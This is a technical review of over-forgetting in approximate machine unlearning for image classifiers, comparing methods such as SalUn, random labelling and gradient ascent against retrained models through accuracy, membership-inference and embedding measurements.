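# Over-forgetting in approximate machine unlearning: what happens when forgotten examples are pushed away from their class clusters

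## Machine unlearning, class clusters and the meaning of over-forgetting

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Erasing a photograph from a database does not change a model already trained on it, because training has adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the photograph. Approximate unlearning methods edit those weights directly. Many overcorrect, so the edited model rates the deleted photograph as less typical of its class than a model trained without it would. This excess is called over-forgetting, and most of the evidence about it comes from image classifiers.

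### Why retraining sets the standard

Privacy law is the usual motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (Seo, Kim and Han) connects this right to the tendency of neural networks to memorise training examples. Membership inference attacks exploit this tendency. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as identifying whether a given example was part of a model's training data. Operators may also want to remove poisoned examples, which *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) notes can occur in material scraped from the web. These examples can degrade a model or plant a backdoor in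 it, a hidden trigger that changes its output.

The simplest solution is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set, which is all the training data except the unwanted examples, known as the forget set. The forget set has no influence on this retrained model, so researchers use the model's behaviour as the reference for correct forgetting, although some work on deleting whole classes sets a different aim.

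In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) took about 43 minutes to retrain ResNet-18, a small image network, on nine tenths of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Their method for editing the existing model took under three minutes. Retraining once at that speed is acceptable, but deletion requests keep arriving, and production models are far larger. Retraining also requires the whole retain set, which the operator may no longer be able to access. Approximate unlearning therefore starts from the original model, trained on all the data, and alters it to produce, in a fraction of the time, an unlearned model that should behave like the retrained one. There is usually no guarantee that it does, so researchers have to check by experiment.

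### Embeddings and class clusters

An image classifier's backbone, which makes up most of the network, converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. The classifier head, often a single layer, converts the embedding into a probability for each class. Training brings the embeddings of images in the same class together until the head can separate them from those of other classes. The region where a class's embeddings gather is its class cluster.

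In the embedding space of a CIFAR-10 classifier, trucks form a cluster. The automobile cluster is nearby, since images of both contain wheels, windows and roads, while the frog cluster is far away. A truck with an unusually car-like front might sit at the edge of the truck cluster, on the automobile side.

Suppose someone asks for one ordinary truck photograph to be deleted from a model's training data. A model retrained without it has still seen thousands of other trucks, so it will usually place the photograph in the truck cluster. An unlearning method that moves the photograph into the frog cluster has introduced an error into the model.

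That expectation depends on which examples leave the training data. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, distinguish two main cases:

- In random forgetting, the forget set is a random draw from all the classes, so every class keeps most of its members and every cluster survives retraining.
- In class forgetting, the forget set is an entire class. A model retrained without any trucks has no truck cluster, and the deleted trucks have to land somewhere else, mostly among the automobiles.

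Partial-class deletion, which removes some members of a class and keeps the rest in training, lies between the two. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses it on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and points out that the class label alone then no longer determines what the retrained model predicts for a deleted example. Real requests may look more like this than like a random draw. *FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who closes an account. The shopper's records would be concentrated in a few categories, whereas the random samples used in most experiments are nearly balanced across classes.

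### The standard methods

Four methods recur in the literature, and all of them use the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A classifier's loss on an example is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

Gradient ascent changes the model's weights to increase the loss on the deleted examples (the forget set), whereas training reduces it. In its plain form it uses no retained data. Jia and colleagues report that it takes about 2% as long as retraining.

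Random labelling assigns each deleted example a random wrong label and trains the model on it. A deleted image of a truck might be relabelled "frog" or "ship". Many versions add a second loss term that trains the model on the retain set with its true labels, to protect performance on that set.

SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, is random labelling that updates only part of the network. It computes how sensitive the loss on the forget set is to each weight, then updates the weights with the highest sensitivity (half of all weights by default) and freezes the rest. It also trains on the retain set with true labels.

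SalUn's choice of weights may not matter. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) replaced SalUn's selection with a random one of the same size, and then with no selection, keeping the loss and the computing budget fixed. After class forgetting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the forgotten class was equally recoverable from the network's internal representations in all three conditions. The experiment does not cover random forgetting, where SalUn's reported advantage is largest, but it is a reason to see SalUn as a variety of random labelling rather than a different kind of method.

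Fine-tuning on the retain set trains the original model for a few more passes over only the data that stays. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to forget examples they are no longer trained on. Because the training doesn't directly target the forget set, the usual risk is that the model forgets too little.

Seo and colleagues call both random labels and reversed gradients "mislearning", because both give the model incorrect supervision. In their view, the purpose of unlearning is to erase what the model additionally learned from the forget set, not to make it answer wrongly.

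### Over-forgetting, under-forgetting and faithful forgetting

Yu and colleagues turn the comparison with retraining into a rule for single examples. Take a deleted example whose true class is *c*. Let *p* be the probability that the retrained model gives to *c*, let *q* be the probability that the unlearned model gives to it, and let *τ* be a small positive tolerance. Then:

- if *q* > *p* + *τ*, the unlearned model under-forgets the example;
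- if *q* lies within *τ* of *p*, it forgets the example faithfully;
- if *q* < *p* − *τ*, it over-forgets the example.

Suppose the retrained model assigns a deleted image of a truck a 0.90 probability of being a truck, and the tolerance is 0.05. An unlearned model that assigns 0.99 has under-forgotten the image, and one that assigns 0.88 has forgotten it faithfully. One that assigns 0.60 has over-forgotten it, even though "truck" is still its top prediction and its accuracy would not change.

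Comparisons with a retrained model need some tolerance because retraining results vary from run to run. When Fan and colleagues repeated their experiment ten times, the retrained models' error rate on the forget set averaged 5.24%, with a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. A gap no bigger than the difference between two retraining runs is weak evidence about the unlearning method.

The rule cannot detect over-forgetting in class forgetting, where every example of a class is deleted. A model retrained without trucks gives the label "truck" a probability close to zero, so *p* − *τ* is negative and no value of *q* can fall below it. The rule can detect over-forgetting in random forgetting and partial-class deletion, where some examples of the class remain in the training data.

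A second version of the definition uses embeddings. A deleted example is over-forgotten if it lies clearly farther from the centre of its class cluster in the unlearned model than in the retrained model. Separately trained networks do not share a scale, so each distance has to be relative to something in the same model, such as the typical spread of the retained examples in that cluster. The right measure of distance also varies with the network. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues found that embeddings in the two transformers (a network design now common in vision) they studied lie close to the surface of a sphere and gather around a direction, which makes the angle between embeddings a more natural measure than straight-line distance. In class forgetting, the retrained model has no cluster for the class, so the comparison has to be with the regions where that model puts the deleted examples instead.

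The two tests can give different results. Changing only the classifier head alters the output probabilities without moving any embeddings, so a model can over-forget an example according to the probability test but not the embedding test.

### Damage to examples outside the forget set

Over-forgetting concerns the deleted examples, while collateral damage concerns all other data, both the retained training examples and new images. Dolgova and Stich call this damage collateral forgetting and count only degradation that retraining would have avoided. That qualification matters most when the deletion is large. If a request removes most of the truck images, even a retrained model will recognise new trucks less well, so only the unlearned model's losses beyond that count as collateral damage.

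A method could in principle displace the deleted trucks and leave the retained ones in place, or blur the boundary between trucks and automobiles while treating the deleted images correctly on average. Experiments therefore have to measure the two problems separately.

Papers use "over-unlearning" and "over-forgetting" for either problem. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), over-unlearning means harm to the model's ability on retained data, especially near the forget set. The proposed score compares the unlearned model with the original model's output after masking, not with a retrained model. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) uses the same word for the loss of accuracy that a malicious deletion request causes on a different class. Fan and colleagues write that some methods "over-forget" when an image generator that has unlearned airplanes draws poor pictures of the classes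 it was supposed to keep. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026) prefer "collateral damage", which they measure on retained examples whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as those of the forget set.

### The usual scores

Most papers report accuracy on three sets of images. Forget accuracy is the share of deleted examples that the unlearned model still classifies correctly; some papers report the error rate on these examples and call it "unlearning accuracy". Retain accuracy is the share classified correctly in the retain set, and test accuracy is the share classified correctly among images that no model trained on. When a whole class is forgotten, Jia and colleagues exclude it from the test images.

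A fourth score comes from membership inference. Jia and colleagues use an attack based on the model's confidence and report the percentage of deleted examples that it labels as non-training data. Other papers, including that of Seo and colleagues, report the attack's success instead, which falls when the first measure rises. The average gap is the mean of the absolute differences between the unlearned and retrained models on all four scores.

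The results below are from Fan and colleagues, for a ResNet-18 made to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The average gap is in percentage points, and all other columns except running time are percentages. Forget accuracy is 100 minus the published error rate.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Labelled non-training | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
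| Retraining | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 4.12 | 0.13 |
| Random labelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 | 2.64 |
| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 | 2.66 |

The retrained model classifies 94.76% of the deleted images correctly, almost the same as its 94.26% on test images, because it trained on neither set. A lower forget accuracy is therefore not better in itself. Ranking the methods by lowest forget accuracy would put random labelling first, yet it has the largest average gap of the four. Jia and colleagues write that for unlearning accuracy "a higher value is not necessarily better", and that closeness to the retrained model is what counts.

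The same holds for membership inference. On the retrained model, the attack labels only 12.88% of the deleted images as non-training data, although the model trained on none of them. This weak attack treats confident predictions as a sign of training, and many deleted images are easy enough for the model to classify confidently without having trained on them. A score of 100% would therefore be far from the reference, and the 37.36% for random labelling suggests unusually low confidence on the deleted images rather than better privacy.

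Different metrics can also suggest opposite conclusions about the same model. When Fan and colleagues deleted half of the training data instead of a tenth, random labelling left forget accuracy at 95.20%, about three points above retraining, which looks like under-forgetting. But the attack labelled 41.95% of the deleted images as non-training data, against 19.29% for retraining, which looks like over-forgetting. One model can produce both results if it still picks the right class but with much less confidence.

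The average gap hides this because it uses absolute differences, which discard the direction of each error. It also compares totals over the whole forget set, so an over-forgotten image can cancel out an under-forgotten one. Yu and colleagues found both errors in the same unlearned model when the forget set was spread unevenly across classes. A small average gap is therefore good evidence that the totals match, but weaker evidence about any particular image.

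Membership scores can also depend heavily on the ratio of training to test samples given to the attack. In experiments on pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed, *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) reports that slightly changing this ratio could move four of its five indicators to any value between 0 and 1.

Seo and colleagues showed that changing only a model's last layer can be enough to achieve good output scores for forgetting. For class forgetting on CIFAR-10, they retrained that layer of the original model on a small part of the retain set. Forget accuracy fell from 92.9% to zero, which matches full retraining, and the membership attack's success rate fell from 0.91 to 0.00, below the retrained model's 0.37. Because the backbone had not changed, every deleted image kept its original embedding.

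## Predictions on deleted examples: retrained models against unlearned ones

A retrained model has never seen the deleted examples, but it has usually seen many others like them. To test what such a model predicts for deleted examples, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (*CoUn*, 2025) retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once without a random 10% of the images and once without any trucks. The original model had classified all of the deleted trucks correctly.

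After the random deletion, the retrained model classified 97.42% of the deleted trucks as trucks, 1.23% as automobiles, 0.40% as ships and 0.38% as airplanes. Correct forgetting therefore changes the top prediction for fewer than 3% of the deleted trucks. After the deletion of the whole class, the retrained model never predicted "truck". It classified 69.32% of the trucks as automobiles, 13.47% as airplanes and 12.60% as ships, and assigned fewer than 5% to the six animal classes.

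Trucks are easy to recognise, but retrained models are much less accurate on deleted examples from harder classes. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for men, women, boys and babies. When Khalil and colleagues deleted a random 10% of that dataset and retrained VGG-16, an older image network, it classified only 49.53% of the deleted men as men. It classified another 15.18% as women and 10.06% as boys. For this class, correct forgetting means that about half of the top predictions change. Accuracy on deleted examples also depends on what remains in the training data. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) removed one kind of image from a broader class but kept the rest. Their retrained model put 80% of the deleted sea images in the right broad class, but only 3% of the deleted rockets.

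### Deleted images should look like unseen ones

After random forgetting, the model retrained by Fan and colleagues was about as accurate on deleted images as on test images, as were the models Khalil and colleagues retrained on three datasets. With 10% of CIFAR-100 deleted, the retrained ResNet-18 misclassified 24.26% of the deleted images and 24.44% of the test images. The two rates were 36.16% and 36.18% on TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, and 4.81% and 5.33% on CIFAR-10.

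Yoo, Han and colleagues found the same in *PeriUn* with different networks and forget sets. They deleted 3,000 random images in each of four combinations of dataset and network, and the retrained models' accuracy on deleted and test images differed by less than half a percentage point in every case. They also compared confidence, which they define as the highest probability the model gives to any class. In the retrained models, the confidence curves for deleted and test images overlapped. In the original models, the curve for the images later deleted matched the curve for the other training images.

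After correct unlearning, a model's predictions on randomly deleted examples should therefore resemble its predictions on examples it has never seen. This doesn't hold when deletions are uneven across classes. If a request removes most of the truck images, the deleted images come mainly from a class on which the retrained model is weaker, while the test images still cover all classes equally.

The comparison also needs a model retrained with the original model's training recipe. After deleting 10% of CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues report 64% test accuracy for their retrained ResNet-18, while Khalil and colleagues report 76% for theirs. Their forget set was slightly uneven, but most of the difference probably comes from the training recipe. An unlearned model with 70% accuracy on the deleted images would score too high compared with the first retrained model and too low compared with the second.

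Yoo and colleagues sorted the deleted images by the original model's confidence and found that retraining affected them unequally. Predictions barely changed for high-confidence images, while low-confidence images lost more confidence and accounted for most of the new errors. They call the low-confidence images peripheral because these tend to lie near the boundary between two classes. The prediction for an odd truck near the automobiles may well depend on having that image in the training data, unlike the prediction for an ordinary truck in the middle of its cluster.

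### How unlearned models deviate

Yu and colleagues compared SalUn with retraining after deleting a random 20% of CIFAR-100. For each deleted image, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the true class. SalUn's probabilities were lower overall than the retrained model's, as they were in other combinations of dataset, network and deletion size. SalUn's training on the retain set therefore did not prevent over-forgetting. Because the comparison is between whole distributions, it shows that over-forgetting predominated but not how many images were affected.

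Plain random labelling can lower accuracy on deleted examples far below the retrained model's. In Yoo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the retrained ResNet-50 classified 76.15% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 73.20% for SalUn and only 48.70% for random labelling. On TinyImageNet with VGG-16, random labelling reached 29.63%, about half of the retrained model's 59.90%.

Gradient ascent deviated in the opposite direction, leaving accuracy on the deleted images at 99.92% in the same CIFAR-100 experiment, which is severe under-forgetting. The method directly raises the loss on those images, but Yoo and colleagues probably ran it with mild settings, since the model's test accuracy also stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's. Whether a method over-forgets depends on how strong its updates are and how long it runs, as well as on its loss.

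He and colleagues deleted 1% of CIFAR-100 and tracked accuracy on the deleted images during unlearning. With methods that assign wrong labels, accuracy fell to the retrained model's level and then kept falling. A researcher who has a retrained model can stop when the two accuracies match, but an operator who is unlearning to avoid retraining can't make that comparison and may train for longer to be safe.

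In class forgetting, unlearned models differ from retrained ones in the classes they assign to deleted images. Khalil and colleagues tested NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. After the truck class was deleted, the NegGrad+ model classified 43.56% of the trucks as automobiles, compared with 69.32% for the retrained model. It assigned about 23% to classes other than automobile, airplane and ship, five times the retrained model's share. SalUn came much closer to retraining, classifying 66.05% as automobiles.

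The usual scores did not show this difference. Neither NegGrad+ nor the retrained model classified any deleted truck as a truck, and the membership attack labelled all the trucks as non-training data for both models. The average gap between the two models was 0.02 percentage points. Forget accuracy measures only how many deleted images are still assigned to their original class, so a truck classified as a frog counts the same as one classified as an automobile.

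### Uneven deletion requests

Yu and colleagues built long-tailed forget sets, in which a few classes supply most of the deleted images, to imitate the uneven deletion requests of real users. If classes are ranked by how many images they lose, the number lost by the class at rank *k* is proportional to *k*<sup>−*γ*</sup>. At *γ* = 0, every class loses the same number. The tenth class loses a tenth as many as the first at *γ* = 1, and a hundredth as many at *γ* = 2.

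The classes at the top of the ranking are the head and those at the bottom are the tail. Tail classes here have few deleted images, rather than few training images as in most work on unbalanced data. Nearly all of their training data remains, so a retrained model still classifies them well.

The table gives forget accuracy, in percent, for ResNet-18 after the deletion of 30% of CIFAR-100. The last column is in percentage points.

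| *γ* | Retrained model | SalUn | SalUn minus retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.11 | 56.93 | −2.18 |
| 1/4 | 57.13 | 55.19 | −1.94 |
| 1/2 | 50.36 | 48.47 | −1.89 |
| 1 | 19.30 | 21.75 | +2.45 |
| 3/2 | 4.43 | 5.75 | +1.32 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 4.79 | +2.97 |

The retrained model's accuracy collapses because the head classes run out of images. Deleting 30% of the CIFAR-100 training set means deleting 15,000 images, but each class has only 500. At *γ* = 1, a strict power law would take about 2,900 of the 15,000 from the first class alone. The largest head classes presumably lose all their images, which makes the request close to class forgetting for them. By *γ* = 2, almost all the deleted images must belong to classes that the retrained model can hardly recognise.

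SalUn's total moves from below the retrained model's to above it as *γ* rises, but the total doesn't show that SalUn still over-forgets some classes. When Yu and colleagues split the forget set by class, they found that SalUn went from over-forgetting the head classes to under-forgetting them as the imbalance grew, while its over-forgetting of the tail classes became more severe. They describe the tail error as under-forgetting in one sentence, but this is probably a slip, because their main statement of the finding and their measurements both show over-forgetting.

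A likely explanation is that the correct amount of forgetting differs between head and tail images. A retrained model gives a deleted head image a very low probability for its true class, because little of that class remains. SalUn starts from a model that had learned the class well and may not reduce the probability far enough. For a deleted tail image, the retrained model's probability is still high, and the same unlearning update lowers SalUn's probability below it.

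Yu and colleagues show SalUn's split only in plots. Their exact figures are for their own method, which adjusts the push on each image to reduce this problem. In the version without a correction for class size, at *γ* = 2, forget accuracy was still 18.76 points below retraining in the tail classes, though it was 1.22 points above in the head classes and 1.08 points above across the whole forget set. These figures imply that about 99% of the deleted images come from head classes, so the overall figure gives almost no information about a person whose deleted photograph belongs to a tail class.

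### When accuracy and confidence disagree

Fan and colleagues' results for random labelling showed that forget accuracy and membership inference can lead to opposite conclusions. The same happens with SalUn in experiments by Khalil and colleagues, who deleted a random 10% of each dataset and used the same kind of confidence-based attack. All figures are percentages, and ViT is a vision transformer.

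| Dataset and network | Error on deleted images, retrained | Error on deleted images, SalUn | Labelled non-training, retrained | Labelled non-training, SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.81 | 4.31 | 11.02 | 11.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.26 | 20.35 | 48.44 | 52.37 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 36.16 | 34.03 | 63.73 | 67.72 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33.23 | 33.00 | 40.69 | 42.85 |
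| CIFAR-100, ViT | 38.73 | 38.01 | 61.75 | 69.24 |

In every row, SalUn makes fewer errors on the deleted images than the retrained model does, which suggests under-forgetting, but the attack labels more of those images as non-training data for SalUn than for the retrained model, which suggests over-forgetting. Some of the differences, including both on CIFAR-10, are no larger than the variation between runs. The conflict between the two measures is clearest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

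Both results can be correct if the model has lost confidence in its right answers. Take ten deleted images, and suppose that the attack labels an image as non-training data if its true class has a probability below 0.80. The probabilities for the true class might be as follows, where 0.30 means that another class comes first:

| Images | Retrained model | Unlearned model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
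| 1 to 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Faithful forgetting |
| 5 to 7 | 0.95 | 0.65 | Over-forgetting |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Under-forgetting |
| 9 and 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Faithful forgetting |

The retrained model classifies seven images correctly and the unlearned model eight, but the attack labels three images as non-training data in the retrained model and six in the unlearned one. The difference in forget accuracy comes only from image 8. The unlearned model is less confident than the retrained one on images 5 to 7, but this doesn't affect forget accuracy because it still classifies them correctly.

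Random labelling can easily produce this pattern. When a deleted truck is relabelled "frog", the loss on it falls as probability moves from "truck" to "frog", even if "truck" remains the most probable class. Training on the retained trucks pushes probability back towards "truck", so the model may still classify the deleted truck correctly, but with low confidence.

He and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration, because they first tuned each method until its forget accuracy was close to the retrained model's. They then applied an attack based on entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability over many. They report the share of deleted images that the attack recognises as training data, so a lower score means that the images look more forgotten. With 10% of CIFAR-100 deleted, the retrained model had a forget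 accuracy of 74.76% and the attack recognised 55.05% of the deleted images. For SalUn, forget accuracy was 75.14%, but the attack recognised only 17.38%. For random labelling with training on the retain set, the figures were 74.59% and 4.01%. He and colleagues concede that the attack is a poor guide to whether an image was in the training data, but it still detects a large difference between models whose forget accuracy is almost identical.

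The size of the disagreement depends on the experiment. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, Yoo and colleagues found that SalUn's forget accuracy was only 3 points below retraining, but the attack labelled 91.79% of the deleted images as non-training data, against 46.07% for the retrained model. Both measures pointed to over-forgetting, but the difference in accuracy was small despite a very large change in confidence.

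A membership score depends on the attack's threshold as well as on the model's confidence. Jia and colleagues train the attack separately for each model on a mixture of retained and test images, and Khalil and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues follow their version. The threshold, which is the confidence level that separates the two groups, can therefore differ between the retrained and unlearned models. SalUn also changes how its model treats test images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with ResNet-18, its test accuracy was 72.02%, against 75.56% for retraining. Part of a difference in membership scores could come from a shift in the threshold instead of a change in how the model treats the deleted images.

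Yoo and colleagues measured confidence more directly on CIFAR-10 by calculating the distance between the model's full set of probabilities and a perfectly confident correct answer, which requires no attack and no threshold. SalUn's outputs on the deleted images were farther from that answer than the retrained model's, even though SalUn classified more of the images correctly (94.36% against 92.55%), so the loss of confidence in that experiment was real. We can't make a similar check with the tables from Yu and colleagues, because the membership score they report for each retrained model is 100 minus its forget accuracy, apart from rounding.

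The two measures do not always disagree. When Khalil and colleagues deleted half of CIFAR-100 instead of a tenth, SalUn under-forgot on both measures with ResNet-18, although the disagreement remained with ViT. NegGrad+ showed the reverse pattern when 10% of TinyImageNet was deleted. It made more errors on the deleted images than retraining did (38.01% against 36.16%), but the attack labelled fewer of them as non-training data (57.84% against 63.73%). This could happen if NegGrad+ pushes a minority of images into the wrong class and leaves the model too confident about the rest.

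In the CIFAR-100 experiment with ResNet-18, the model unlearned with SalUn misclassified 20.35% of the deleted images and 27.98% of the test images. If SalUn had made the deleted images look unseen, the two rates would be about equal, as they are after retraining. The model still classified the deleted images more accurately than the test images, even though the attack scored them as less familiar than it should have. By this test, the model kept more of its ability to label the deleted images correctly than of its confidence in them.

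An unlearned model can make as many errors on the deleted images as a retrained model does, but on different images. Yoo and colleagues looked at the deleted images on which the original model had been most confident, most of them ordinary and easy to recognise. The retrained model still classified these correctly and made its errors mainly on the peripheral images. The model unlearned with SalUn also misclassified some of the easy images.

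## Embeddings of deleted examples: plots and measurements against a retrained model

Predictions alone can't show whether a deleted image has left its class cluster, because a change to the classifier head can lower confidence without moving any embedding. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that a model can even match a retrained one in every output while its embeddings differ. A head for ten classes computes ten scores from ResNet-18's 512-dimensional embeddings, so an embedding can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing the scores. The proof starts with a retrained model and shifts the embedding of every deleted image along one of these directions. The outputs stay the same, but the embeddings are no longer where retraining put them.

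### What t-SNE and UMAP plots can show

Most plots of deleted examples use t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions and aims mainly to keep neighbours close together. For each image, it converts the distances to all other images into probabilities, giving nearly all the probability to the closest few. It then searches for a two-dimensional arrangement of points that gives similar probabilities. UMAP, a newer alternative, links each image to its nearest neighbours and draws the resulting network by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

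Both methods are fairly good at keeping close neighbours together but much less reliable about everything else. They adjust to how crowded each region is, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. The width of a gap between clusters means little, and a different setting or random start can rearrange the whole plot. Each model's plot is also arranged separately, so a point's position in one can't be meaningfully compared with its position in another.

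If a deleted truck image appears among the frogs in the plot, its nearest neighbours in the embedding space are probably frogs. If it appears in empty space, its nearest neighbours are probably no longer trucks, but the plot doesn't measure how far it has moved.

### SalUn in two deletion settings

Yu and colleagues used t-SNE to compare SalUn with retraining after deleting 20% of CIFAR-100 from ResNet-18. The forget set was mildly uneven (*γ* = 0.25). Under their power law, the most affected class loses about 240 of its 500 images and the least affected about 76, so every class keeps more than half its images and its cluster should survive retraining. The plot covers six classes, two each from the head, middle and tail. The deleted images stayed close to the retained images of the same class in the retrained model, whereas SalUn pushed them far away.

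This plot is the most direct picture of over-forgetting in embedding space, and it agrees with the low probabilities that SalUn gave to deleted images in the same group's experiments. But it shows only six of the hundred classes, and Yu and colleagues did not measure any distances. If SalUn had moved an image next to one of the other 94 classes, the image might look isolated because the plot omits its new neighbours.

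After class forgetting, SalUn makes the opposite error. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, removed the automobile class from CIFAR-10 and plotted ResNet-18's embeddings of test images. The automobiles and trucks mixed in a single cluster in the retrained model, but the automobiles still had a cluster of their own in the SalUn model. In a model retrained on CIFAR-100 without beavers, the beavers mixed with the shrews, their nearest class.

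Another method, l2ul, which uses only the original model and the deleted examples, scattered the automobiles over several parts of the space. This is also an error, because the retrained model gathers them among the trucks. SCAR, which uses unrelated images to preserve the model's other abilities, moved some of the automobiles towards similar classes but left the rest where they were.

### Why one method can err in both directions

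Retraining keeps the class cluster in one setting and dissolves it in the other, but SalUn trains on wrong labels in both.

The easiest way for the network to stop predicting the original label also differs. If the whole class is being deleted, changing the head is enough. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show this for an idealised network in which all the embeddings of a class have collapsed to one point and the head's weights for that class point towards it. They assume that the embeddings stay fixed during unlearning. Under gradient ascent, the best weights for the deleted class then point directly away from its cluster. The model never predicts the class again, although the embeddings of its images are still packed together. A similar argument applies to random labelling.

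When Gao and colleagues applied random labelling to the head alone, accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 class fell to zero and accuracy on the other classes was 93.39%, slightly better than the 92.93% they got by updating the whole network. Seo and colleagues got a similar result in their experiment with the last layer. Even when random labelling updated the whole network, output accuracy on the deleted class fell within the first few steps, while the class remained easy to recover from the embeddings throughout.

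This shortcut doesn't work if some trucks stay in the training data, because reversing the "truck" weights would ruin predictions for them. To give a deleted truck a different output from a very similar retained one, the backbone has to move their embeddings apart. That would explain why SalUn leaves the cluster intact when a whole class is deleted and the cluster should dissolve, but pushes deleted images out of the cluster when only part of the class is deleted and they should stay. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both settings with the same network and measurements.

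### Comparing models that do not share coordinates

If two networks were trained separately, subtracting one's embedding of an image from the other's is usually meaningless. This applies to comparing a deleted image's embeddings in the unlearned and retrained models. The head can compensate for any rotation of the embeddings, so two networks can store the same information in different coordinates. A sound comparison measures relations between embeddings within each model and then compares those relations across models.

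The simplest relation is an image's distance from the centre of its class, divided by the usual radius of the cluster. Let *h*(*x*) be the embedding of a deleted image *x*, let *m* be the mean embedding of the retained images in its class, and let *R* be the median distance of those retained images from *m*. The ratio is

*d*(*x*) = ‖*h*(*x*) − *m*‖ / *R*

In an invented example, the truck cluster in a retrained model has a radius of 4 and a deleted truck lies 5 from the centre, so its ratio of distance to radius is 1.25. In the unlearned model, the radius is 10 and the same truck lies 22 from the centre, for a ratio of 2.2. The raw distance is 4.4 times as large, but much of that increase is a difference in scale. Relative to its cluster, the truck lies 1.76 times as far out as it does in the retrained model. If it were 12.5 from the centre in the unlearned model, the ratios would match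 and there would be no excess.

The correct ratio is often a little above 1, because training pulls the retained images towards the centre and the retrained model never trained on the deleted image. For transformers, angles may be a better measure than distances.

The labels of an image's neighbours indicate which way it has moved, which the ratio cannot show. This test counts how many of the ten nearest retained images are trucks. A related test assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. In class forgetting there are no retained trucks, so the truck centre has to be computed from the deleted trucks themselves, and the test then measures whether they still form a group.

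A linear probe tests whether the embeddings still separate the deleted class from the others. Researchers freeze the backbone, train a new linear head on all the data with the original labels, including the deleted examples, and record its accuracy on the deleted class. A backbone can score high without retaining anything from the deleted examples, because features learned from automobiles and ships, such as those for wheels and metal surfaces, also help to pick out trucks. The useful figure is therefore the difference between this score and a retrained model's score under the same probe.

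Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of a whole set of images. Run the same *n* images through both models and write each model's embeddings as a matrix with one row per image, *X* for the first model and *Y* for the second. Subtract the mean from each column. The product *XX*ᵀ is now an *n* × *n* table of the similarity between every pair of images within the first model, and *YY*ᵀ is the same table for the second. The linear version of the score is

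CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating either model's embeddings, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score.

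CKA doesn't reliably show whether an unlearning method moved the deleted images too far or not far enough, since either error can lower the score. If researchers compute it on the deleted images alone, subtracting the mean also hides any movement those images make together, so a method could move the truck cluster intact across the space without affecting the score. Cosma and Finke (2026) argue in *RULER* that CKA can't verify one person's deletion request because it summarises a whole set.

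### Leftover structure after class forgetting

Gao and colleagues applied linear probes and the nearest-centre test to networks that had forgotten entire classes. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy, in percent, on test images of the deleted classes. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. All four unlearned models scored below 0.4% on these images by the usual output test.

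| Model | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | CIFAR-10, one class: nearest centre | CIFAR-100, one class: probe | CIFAR-100, one class: nearest centre | CIFAR-100, ten classes: probe | CIFAR-100, ten classes: nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 93.99 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 75.68 |
| Retrained | 77.35 | 47.06 | 85.20 | 70.40 | 60.94 | 43.18 |
| Random labelling | 92.49 | 80.25 | 79.00 | 87.20 | 72.08 | 62.22 |
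| SalUn | 92.57 | 93.70 | 77.80 | 85.60 | 72.66 | 63.34 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 52.00 | 67.20 | 41.40 | 62.32 | 41.24 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 55.30 | 72.40 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 53.58 |

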